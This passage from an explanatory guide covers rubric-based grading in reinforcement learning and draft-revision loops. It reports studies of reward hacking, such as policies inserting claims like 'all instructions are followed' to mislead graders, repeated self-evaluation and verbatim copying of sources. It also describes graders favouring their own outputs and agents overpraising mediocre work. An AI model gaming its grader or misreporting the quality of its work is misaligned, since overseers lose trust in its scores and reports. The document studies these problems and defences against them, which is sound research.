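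Developers can also train a model specifically to grade answers. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts about whether answers followed instructions. The model's F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.52 to 0.73, level with the reasoning model o3-mini.

Their evidence that this reduces hacking is one pair of answers to a request for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the ordinary grader wrote an invitation, discussed its exclamation marks, then rewrote the whole thing repeatedly. The policy trained with the fine-tuned grader wrote one tidy invitation, but it contained ten exclamation marks.

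If a policy improves before it starts to decline, developers could stop training at the right moment, but the training score doesn't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question. Then they calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric in view:

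gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

The calculation averages per token so that long answers don't dominate. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's answers become more like those it would write if it were given the criteria.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end. But stopping at the gap's peak brought only a small benefit. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, it lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training score.

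In the same test, the untrained policy in medicine scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, its score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak grader. To get the policy to meet a known list of criteria, showing it the list worked far better than training it on the score. But this also means the gap can't be used to detect what the rubric omits, so a policy that increasingly writes long, complete and inaccurate answers to satisfy the rubric would appear to be improving.

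Researchers testing such warning signals need training runs where they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) create such runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the grader. They then explore using an AI agent that reads the training logs and tries to identify when the policy started to exploit a bias.

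### Criteria against known tricks

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed the policy adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving higher scores. They added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

The team reports that this solved the problem in its experiments, but doesn't give counts of hacked answers with and without the criteria. The published example is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria, the policy wrote five jokes. Without them, it added a note after most of the jokes saying which requirements they met, praised the set, revised one joke, and repeated the list until the text broke off.

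These criteria may have worked partly because the reward was all-or-nothing. An answer containing self-praise lost the entire reward, whereas in a weighted sum it would lose only a few points and might regain them by misleading the grader elsewhere. An all-or-nothing reward barely improved the policy in Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, but in this team's it worked better than the alternatives. The policy scored 58.1 on the team's benchmark, against 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. The benchmark also gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion.

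General-purpose criteria are a less convincing defence. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added the general requirements from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists to human-written rubrics. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 52.4 to 53.8, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 46.4 to 44.4.

### Rubric Dropout

A policy can rely on a trick when the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make that reward unreliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They score all the answers to one request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. They use the full rubric for evaluation.

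Dropout shouldn't change the average direction of training much, but it makes some rewards noisier than others. If the system drops each criterion with probability f, the variance it adds to an answer's distance from the group mean, in points, is

f(1 − f) × the sum over all criteria of (weight × (verdict − pass rate))²

Among the four café drafts in the earlier training example, Draft D was 5.25 points above the mean and Draft A was 3.75 below. With f = 0.5, Draft D averages 2.6 points above the mean, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Its lead comes from small advantages on all five criteria, so losing a few rarely matters. Draft A averages 1.9 points below, with a standard deviation of 2.6, because most of its deficit comes from just two criteria. By the same logic, an answer that gets ahead through one trick receives an unreliable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only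 as an intuition.

GPT-4o mini was the grader during training for Qwen3 models of three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
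| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In science, the policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak would have been better than continuing either run to the end, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

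For every combination of model size and field, at least one of the two dropout rates improved scores late in training. In a wider set of medical runs, rates from 20% to 50% helped and 60% hurt slightly, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late scores.

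The team, which includes Tyagi, also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. In the same medical setting, its late average was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. One possible reason is that answers also differ on a criterion the policy is just learning to game, so POW3R would give that criterion more weight. The test used a simplified version of POW3R without the original's categories or gradual changes, so it doesn't overturn the gains Tyagi and colleagues measured earlier with rubrics from the same source as the training data.

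Dropout also leaves faulty criteria in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises this objection to remedies applied during training, and its method repairs the rubric before training begins.

### Updating the criteria during training

Rubric writers can't foresee every bad habit a policy will develop, but a model can look for new ones as training proceeds. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so training doesn't favor the better answer.

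OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of answers to each request at every training step. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per request. The new criteria all have positive weights, but some reward avoiding a fault, such as excessive detail.

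Starting from rubrics written by people, OnlineRubrics raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% and its Arena-Hard score from 52.4 to 56.5. Longer answers may account for part of the AlpacaEval gain, which shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after a correction for length. Accuracy on the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The team didn't measure how often the policy exploited its grader, so the results are more direct evidence of better answers than of less hacking.

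In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to search for sources and write research reports, using criteria that change during training. A language model reads all the sampled reports on a question, along with their search results, and writes positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for shared faults. One shared fault was copying sources word for word, which raises the score for accurate citation. A negative criterion can penalise the copying as soon as it appears.

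To limit grading costs, the system deletes added criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. It therefore deletes a negative criterion, such as one against copying, once the policy stops copying, because every report then passes. If copying returns, the model has to detect it again. Favouring criteria with a wide spread of scores also carries the risk that Yang and colleagues suspect in POW3R.

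Training raised the model's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. That gain came from the whole training method, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so we can't tell from it how much hacking the changing criteria prevented.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, its answers score higher and the rubric has to distinguish between better and better ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage. Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty β for moving away from the original model:

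new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.5 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 148, and a reward of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000. Training therefore strongly favours a bad answer that wrongly receives the top score, while misranking two poor answers makes little difference. Under simplified assumptions, the team calculates that a reward that correctly ranks just the best 10% of answers brings a policy close to the best possible result after moderate training, even if it misgrades the rest.

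Zhang and colleagues improve a rubric where it matters most, in telling the best answers apart. They take the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, have GPT-4.1 add or refine criteria that separate them, then rescore the pool and repeat. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The table shows results for policies trained with different medical rubrics. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

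| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the request alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

In longer training runs in medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their scores much longer before declining. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the win rates may partly reflect its own preferences. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria.

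The refined rubrics were still poor at distinguishing between two strong answers, which was what they were designed to do. The initial rubrics gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3% of the time, and the best refined version did so 49.2% of the time. The test counted ties as errors, so these figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. But in more than half the cases, even the best version scored the other answer higher or gave both the same score, as with café Drafts A and C.

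## Running a loop that grades a draft and revises it

A revision loop uses a rubric to improve one text without changing the model that writes it. The writer works from the criteria each draft failed, so the tie between the café's Drafts A and C doesn't matter here.

The loop has six steps:

1. The writer drafts an answer to the request.
2. The grader checks the draft against every criterion and records each verdict with the evidence for it.
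3. The system saves the draft and its score. If the draft meets the stopping rule, or no rounds remain, the system returns the best draft so far.
4. Otherwise, the grader turns each failed criterion into an instruction and lists the criteria that the draft already meets.
5. The writer revises the draft, with the request and the instructions in view.
6. The system returns to step 2 and grades the new draft on every criterion, including those the last draft met.

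The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the core of this procedure with two functions:

feedback = C(request, draft)

new draft = R(request, draft, feedback)

The same language model can act as both C, which criticises, and R, which revises. The survey warns that if the feedback rests on the same misconception as the draft, the revision may only reword the error. For example, a model that misread the lease as excluding upkeep could get the sum wrong and then approve it. A rubric that states the €2,400 difference guards against this, because its author has already done the sum.

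### One round with Drafts A and C

After the first grading, the writers of Drafts A and C receive these instructions:

| | Draft A | Draft C |
|---|---|---|
| C1: price difference | Add that buying is €2,400 cheaper over five years | Keep |
| C2: recommendation | Keep | Recommend buying or leasing |
| C3: upkeep | Keep | Say that the lease includes upkeep |
| C4: length | Stay within 200 words | Cut to 200 words |
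| C5: invented tax saving | Remove the claim | Don't add one |

If Draft A's writer makes both changes and stays within 200 words, the new draft scores 18/18 and the loop stops. But if Draft A recommended leasing because of the tax saving, the revised draft would recommend the more expensive option without a reason, and no criterion in this rubric would catch that.

Suppose Draft C's writer makes room for the two new points by cutting the sentence about the €2,400 price difference. The new draft meets C2, C3 and C4 and makes no tax claim, so its score rises from 9 to 13 out of 18, but it no longer meets the most important criterion. If the grader rechecked only the three criteria that had failed, all three would pass and the loop would stop. Regrading every criterion takes two more verdicts and leads to a second round with one instruction, to restore the price difference while keeping the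 draft within 200 words.

### Who should grade

Having the writer grade its own draft saves setting up a second model or session, but the grades may be too generous. In a March 2026 engineering post about a system for designing web pages and building software, Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore had one Claude agent build the pages and another open them in a browser, score them and write a critique.

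The separate grader was also too lenient at first. It would identify a real problem, then dismiss it as minor and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and needed several rounds to get reasonable grading. Making a separate grader stricter was still much easier than making the writer critical of its own work. The post gives one engineer's observations and doesn't count how often each kind of grader was wrong.

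*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether the same model reviews work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. Song planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had the model look for them. The F1 score, which falls when a reviewer misses errors or reports false ones, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Since a loop grades repeatedly, this favours starting a new grading session each round. However, the reviewers had no rubric, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well a grader checks a stated criterion.

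A fresh session doesn't remove a model's bias towards its own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often each grader passed criteria that an output had actually failed. They divided the rate for the grader's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

On programming problems, where running the code shows whether each verdict is correct, most of the 12 graders had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on this test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio may involve few wrong passes in total. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.7 to 1.5, and some models graded their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. On a test of instruction-following,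 a majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias when two models used a rubric to grade their own and each other's answers. Each model's average score for its own answers was within about 0.01 of its average for the other's. Because the test covered only two models, it shows little more than that the bias isn't universal.

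If the grader in a revision loop wrongly passes a criterion, the writer gets no instruction to fix it. A second model may catch what the first one misses. In a later experiment with the same planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one of these plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. Song also had to discard one run of doubtful origin and couldn't verify the other same-model records, so the results need to be replicated.

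A fresh session is easy to start and is a sensible default. A capable second model is worth trying for criteria that need judgment, but a program should still count the words.

### Showing the writer the criteria in advance

If the writer of Draft C had known about the 200-word limit, the first draft might have met it and saved a round. Rajasekaran gave the design criteria to both the writer and the grader. Even the first pages, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages written without the criteria. In the software projects, the writer and grader also agreed before each stage on what the finished work should do and how to test it. One stage had 27 criteria.

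The benefit depends on the quality of the rubrics. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on example texts and tested it on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The model scored 0.725 when trained without rubrics, 0.719 when trained and tested with rubrics that another model had written in one step, and 0.816 with rubrics built in three steps (listing possible requirements, merging them, then describing each score level). Each set of rubrics also determined which example texts the model learned from, so the gain doesn't come only from seeing the criteria before writing.

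The wording of a criterion can influence the writer in unintended ways. One of Rajasekaran's prompts described the best designs as "museum quality", and the pages began to look alike. A writer who has seen the rubric can also aim at it, so a high score on that rubric is weaker evidence of quality.

A draft still needs grading even when the writer knows the criteria. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide to an Anthropic product, point out that a writer will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded. It won't reopen a web page to check that a quotation it remembers matches the text.

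### Scores, reasons and instructions

Once a draft has failed a criterion, the grader can return a score, explain the verdict or say what to change. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, train a model to do all of these and then rewrite the answer. A first model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that pair, with about eight criteria on average, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A second model takes one criterion at a time and produces four things in a fixed order. For Draft A and C1, they might be:

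| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 5 |
| Reason | The draft never compares the cost of the two options over five years |
| Suggestion | After the recommendation, add that buying costs €2,400 less over five years |
| Rewrite | The full answer with that sentence added |

Du and colleagues call the suggestion "executable" because it specifies both the edit and its content. The reason identifies the gap, but the writer still has to work out how to close it.

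In tests of the system on mathematics and reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored each original answer and its rewrite on the criterion that had guided the rewrite. The rewrite scored higher in 73.17% of cases, the same in 20.11% and lower in 6.72%, so 93.28% of rewrites scored at least as high as the original (the "non-degradation rate"). Without the special training, the underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved 69.49% of answers and had a non-degradation rate of 89.24%.

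Larger models without the training did about as well. One with 14 billion parameters improved 73.79% of answers, and one with 32 billion left 95.68% no worse than before. GPT-5, which graded the rewrites, had also written the training examples, so its grades may have favoured rewrites that resembled its own. Because it graded one criterion at a time, a rewrite that fixed C1 would count as an improvement even if it pushed the draft over the word limit.

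A 4-billion-parameter version improved 73.54% of answers with all four parts of the format, 60.48% without the reason, and 61.57% without the suggestion. A version trained only to rewrite improved 62.35%. Neither the reason nor the suggestion helped without the other, at least for a model that writes its own feedback before revising. A writer who receives feedback from a separate grader might respond differently.

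There is a good argument for sending both the fix and the reason in that case too, because one in five "fail" verdicts in the *ShellBench* sample was wrong. A writer told only to "add a sentence saying that the lease includes upkeep" will probably add it, even if the draft already has one. If the grader also gives the reason, "no sentence mentions upkeep", the writer can check the draft, find the sentence that does, and leave the draft unchanged.

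### How much to change in one round

Sending all the failures together lets the writer plan the revision. The writer of Draft C can see that the draft needs two additions and a cut, and can look for the least useful sentences before adding anything. Given one instruction at a time, the writer might cut the draft to exactly 200 words and then have to cut again after adding the recommendation.

Making one change per round makes it easier to see which edit caused a new problem, but it takes more rounds, and each round could make the draft worse. In the *CriticGen* test, 6.72% of rewrites did worse on the criterion they were meant to improve. If eight rewrites each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.9328⁸, or about 43%.

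A compromise is to send all the failures but limit how much of the draft the writer may change. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) does this for programs that solve optimisation problems. When a program succeeds on fewer than 40% of the test cases, the model may change anything, including the basic algorithm. As the success rate rises, the system restricts the model to smaller and smaller edits, and finally tells it to preserve the program as it is. A writing loop could likewise allow a full rewrite of a draft that fails most criteria, but only local edits to one that fails one or two.

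### Keeping the best draft

Later drafts are often better than earlier ones, but not always. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. *MMG2Skill* (2026), which has AI agents revise their own working instructions after each attempt, also found that the latest version could be worse, especially when the evidence about what had gone wrong was ambiguous.

The simplest precaution is to save every draft and return the one with the highest score, as Zhao and colleagues do when their loop runs out of rounds. A stricter approach is to reject a bad revision immediately. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a model repairs mathematical proofs, and a new version replaces the current best only if it passes or a comparison favours it. Otherwise, the next attempt starts from the old version.

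That paper also took ten faulty proofs of one theorem and tried to repair each five times, with up to 32 revisions per try. The outcome depended more on the starting proof than on chance variation between tries. So when a loop is making no progress, a completely new draft may work better than more repairs to the old one.

Choosing by score has weaknesses too. In the café example, the system would replace Draft C with the version that had lost the €2,400, because that version scored 13 points and Draft C scored 9. An author who considers C1 essential can add a rule that no revision may lose it. Scores also contain grading errors, so the highest of several scores is probably partly due to luck. Grading the top two drafts again takes little effort and helps check the result.

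### When to stop

The most obvious rule is to stop when the draft meets every criterion, but this rule is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader has a 5% chance of wrongly marking each criterion as failed, the writer would have to revise a perfect café draft 23% of the time.

The chance of at least one wrong pass grows with each round. Suppose a draft keeps failing one criterion and the grader wrongly passes it 10% of the time. Over five independent gradings, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the draft meets every other criterion, that wrong pass ends the loop.

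With a threshold below 100%, a draft can fail some criteria and still pass, but how many depends on the weights. Zhao and colleagues accept a draft when it earns 90% of the available points. With 30 equally weighted yes/no criteria, a draft could miss three and still pass. On the café rubric, even a draft that failed only the two-point word limit would score 16/18, or 89%, so a 90% threshold would require it to meet every criterion.

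Every loop also needs a maximum number of rounds. Zhao and colleagues allow five, counting the first draft. Across six writing models, the average number of revisions ranged from 0.68 to 2.45. When they varied the limit for two of the models, most of the improvement came within three rounds and little came after five. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds per web design, which took four hours in total for some designs. The grader's scores rose before levelling off.

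Revision stops helping sooner when the model gets no outside feedback. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise their own answers up to five times on a question-answering test and found almost no gain after the first pass. It recommends using the computation for new answers or outside checks instead.

The pattern of failures can also show when to stop. According to Nowicki and Bhat, if every run reaches its limit with the same kind of complaint, the writer can't act on the feedback and further rounds are wasted. The criterion may be impossible to meet, or two criteria may conflict, so a person should look at the rubric.

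Some tasks don't need any rounds of grading and revision. In one of Rajasekaran's comparisons, a system with a planner, a writer and a grader cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the larger system produced a game-making program that worked. After a stronger Claude model came out, the writer could handle many tasks reliably by itself, so the grader became an unnecessary expense for those tasks.

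### Anthropic's Outcomes feature

Anthropic sells a ready-made version of the loop called Outcomes, which became available to developers in May 2026 as part of its service for running AI agents. The developer supplies a task description for the writer and a rubric for the grader. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the grader works in a separate context window, so it doesn't see the conversation in which the writer produced the draft. It scores each criterion independently and explains which ones passed or failed. Nowicki and Bhat add that every round gets a new grader, which uses the same model and tools as the writer. The separate context prevents the writer's reasoning from influencing the verdicts, but using the same model leaves any bias it has towards its own work.

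The loop runs for up to 3 rounds by default, and the developer can raise the limit to 20. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| needs_revision | At least one criterion failed and rounds remain | The writer starts another round |
| max_iterations_reached | The loop has used all its rounds | The writer gets a closing turn, with no more grading |
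| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task description | The session goes idle |
| interrupted | The user stopped the work | The user can set a new task |

The documentation describes no step that goes back to an earlier draft, so a developer who wants the best version should save each one.

Anthropic's product announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), claims that agents using Outcomes beat an ordinary prompting loop by up to 10 points in task success, with the largest gains on difficult problems. It also claims that task success improved by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or say who judged success.

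Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will by default approve almost anything. If a criterion says only that a report must "cover" a subject, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the report without opening a source. They recommend making the rubric more specific than the task and requiring evidence, such as a fetched page, before any pass. The rubric should describe what counts as proof but leave the method open, because a prescribed command may not be available and the check would then be skipped without warning.

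They also advise ruling out likely shortcuts, specifying the feedback format and listing what the grader should ignore, so that it doesn't send work back over style. Anyone without a rubric can show Claude a good example of finished work, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria.

Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the loop with a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. The task lists seven topics, and the rubric defines what counts as covering each one. For "demand charges", the fees utilities charge for peak power use, the brief must give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. For the finances of a named operator, it must give the profit or loss from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report (Form 10-K or 10-Q) and cite the filing itself on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. The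 grader must also open every cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim.

| Draft | Topics covered adequately | What the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 7 | No figure for demand charges, and a news site as the source for the loss of EVgo, a charging company |
| Second | 6 of 7 | An earnings press release as the source for EVgo's loss |
| Third | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

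The second rejection shows the value of precise wording. The writer had found EVgo's loss on the SEC's website, as the rubric required, but in a press release attached to an 8-K. The grader rejected this source, which would have passed if the rubric had required only a page on that website. The writer then found the 10-K, and the whole run finished in just under 13 minutes.

The third draft still had two faults that the grader missed. The rubric required the most recent report, but the grader accepted a 10-K covering 2024. EVgo's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which covers 2025, had been public since 9 March when the run took place on 6 May 2026. The rubric also required quotations to support the claims they accompany, but the quotation for the loss was only a table heading that gave the statement's name and dates, without the loss figure.

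Both requirements were in the rubric, so the grader should have caught both faults. More specific instructions might have helped, such as "look up the date of the company's latest filing" and "pass a quotation about a loss only if it contains the amount."

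## How much revision improves an output, and why

A writer in a revision loop gets another attempt at the text, usually learns which criteria the last draft failed, and sometimes sees the whole rubric. Any of these could explain why a later draft is better, and they take different amounts of work to provide. Another attempt requires no rubric. Showing the writer a rubric requires writing one, and reporting which criteria a draft failed also requires grading the draft.

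### RefineBench

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each in *RefineBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, statistics, law and the humanities. The problems come from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university entrance essays. Each problem has a checklist of yes/no items, 9.9 on average. For most problems, language models wrote the items from a reference answer and the team corrected them. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

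A model gets up to five turns, one for a first answer and four for revisions. In self-refinement, the model is told to keep improving its answer, or to stop if nothing is left to improve. A second condition adds the full checklist to the prompt, but no verdicts. In guided refinement, the prompt lists the items that the last answer failed, reworded as instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems passed at each turn.

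| Model and help received | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no help | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all criteria | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed criteria | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no help | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all criteria | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
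| Llama 3.1 70B, failed criteria | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

Trying again without the criteria added 1.8 points to Gemini's score. Giving it the criteria added another 44.5, and telling it which ones it had failed added 18.9 more. Llama started much lower, but its gains were similar (−0.1, 43.6 and 21.5).

The verdicts made little difference to the first revision, where Llama did slightly better with the whole checklist than with a list of its failures. They helped more in later revisions, probably because each new set shows what still needs fixing, while a model that has only the criteria gets the same prompt every turn. A developer who plans only one revision might therefore do nearly as well by showing the writer the rubric as by grading the draft first, though only these two models were tested with the criteria.

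Strict scoring makes the gains look larger than they are. Gemini's first answers met 72.5% of the checklist items and its fifth answers under guided refinement met 98.4%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 65 under strict scoring. Revision without help slightly lowered the share of items met, to 71.4%, even though the pass rate rose.

Some items also reveal the answer. One biology problem lists eight groups of species and traits and asks which three are correct, and a checklist item names them as 1, 4 and 8. A model that receives this item can copy the numbers without knowing any biology. C1 in the café rubric would reveal the €2,400 in the same way. The café owner would still get the right answer, but a high score under guided refinement doesn't show that a model could have repaired its own reasoning.

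**Partial feedback.** In another experiment, the team drew feedback from only half of each checklist. The models fixed the failures they were told about but made little progress on the other half. A fault that the rubric doesn't cover may therefore survive revision. If the writer of Draft A heard only about the missing price comparison, the invented tax saving would probably stay.

Small models gained much less from guidance. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.4% to 30.1%, and the 1-billion-parameter version reached only 1.8%. The paper's abstract overstates the results for large models when it says that open models with more than 70 billion parameters can reach near-perfect levels. DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.4%, but Llama 3.1 405B reached only 64.9%, less than the 70-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a far smaller model, reached 89.5%.

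Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, 98.4%. GPT-5 had one of the best first-turn scores, 27.5%, but ended guided refinement at 79.0%. The team capped outputs at 10,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of GPT-5's longer attempts.

The study's 34 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do unaided. The benefit of seeing the criteria may last longer, because even a much stronger model can't always guess what a particular grader wants.

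### Why another attempt adds so little

Across the 34 models, four rounds of unaided revision changed the pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 points. On average, models stopped on their own around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers still failed. Models that continued longer did not score higher.

A revision can spoil something that was right as well as fix something that was wrong. Let p be the share of criteria that a draft meets, f the chance that a revision fixes a failed criterion, and b the chance that it breaks one that was met. Then, on average:

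change in the share met = (1 − p) × f − p × b

For Gemini's first answers, p was 0.725, so revision improves such an answer only if f is more than about 2.6 times b (0.725/0.275). For a draft that meets 90% of its criteria, f has to be more than nine times b. The better the draft, the more precisely the writer has to tell its faults from its strengths, and verdicts identify both.

DeepSeek-R1 revised its outputs poorly without help. Its first revision changed little. In its second, 8.1% of all checklist items went from failed to met, but 19.1% went from met to failed. It fixed about 14% of the items it had failed and broke 43% of those it had met. The share of items met fell from 44.3% to 33.7%. The strict pass rate stayed at about 8% throughout, so it didn't reflect this decline.

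Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each answer was 70% shorter in the second turn than in the first. In one case from the third turn, the model mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent and did not try another approach. When the prompt listed its failures, the same model improved from 8.1% to 91.4%, so it was able to make the repairs.

Unaided revision raised scores more in law than in science and mathematics. On law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. In science and mathematics, changes for the leading models ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 points. Perhaps this is because a model can improve a law essay just by adding an issue it left out, but has to replace a wrong derivation.

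### When fixing one fault causes others

Long reports contain more that a revision can make worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. Each agent wrote a report on a question with its own expert rubric. One language model gave the report full, half or no credit for each criterion, and another then wrote feedback about one criterion the report had not fully met. The last column below is the unweighted average over three sets of questions, in percentage points.

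| Agent | Requested fix made | Criteria met earlier that got worse | Change in rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −5.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −10.1 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −8.5 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | +0.3 |

The agents nearly always made the changes requested in the feedback, but four of the five ended up with a worse report. Suppose a report meets 12 of 20 criteria. A revision that fixes one failure but weakens the report on 30% of those 12 criteria makes it worse on three or four.

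Requests for format changes, such as bullet points or clearer sections, also made the reports worse on between 14% and 28% of the criteria they had met, although such requests give no reason to touch the content. The worst losses were in the citations. Sources supported over 70% of the cited claims in Sonar's reports before revision, but less than 17% after a request simply to reflect and revise.

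These results seem hard to reconcile with Gemini's 94.7% under guided refinement. One difference is that the RefineBench prompt listed every failure at every turn, so if a revision broke something, the next prompt included an instruction to fix it. The research agents received feedback on one failure at a time. Their reports were also long, and with each new version they could drop material that the feedback had not criticized.

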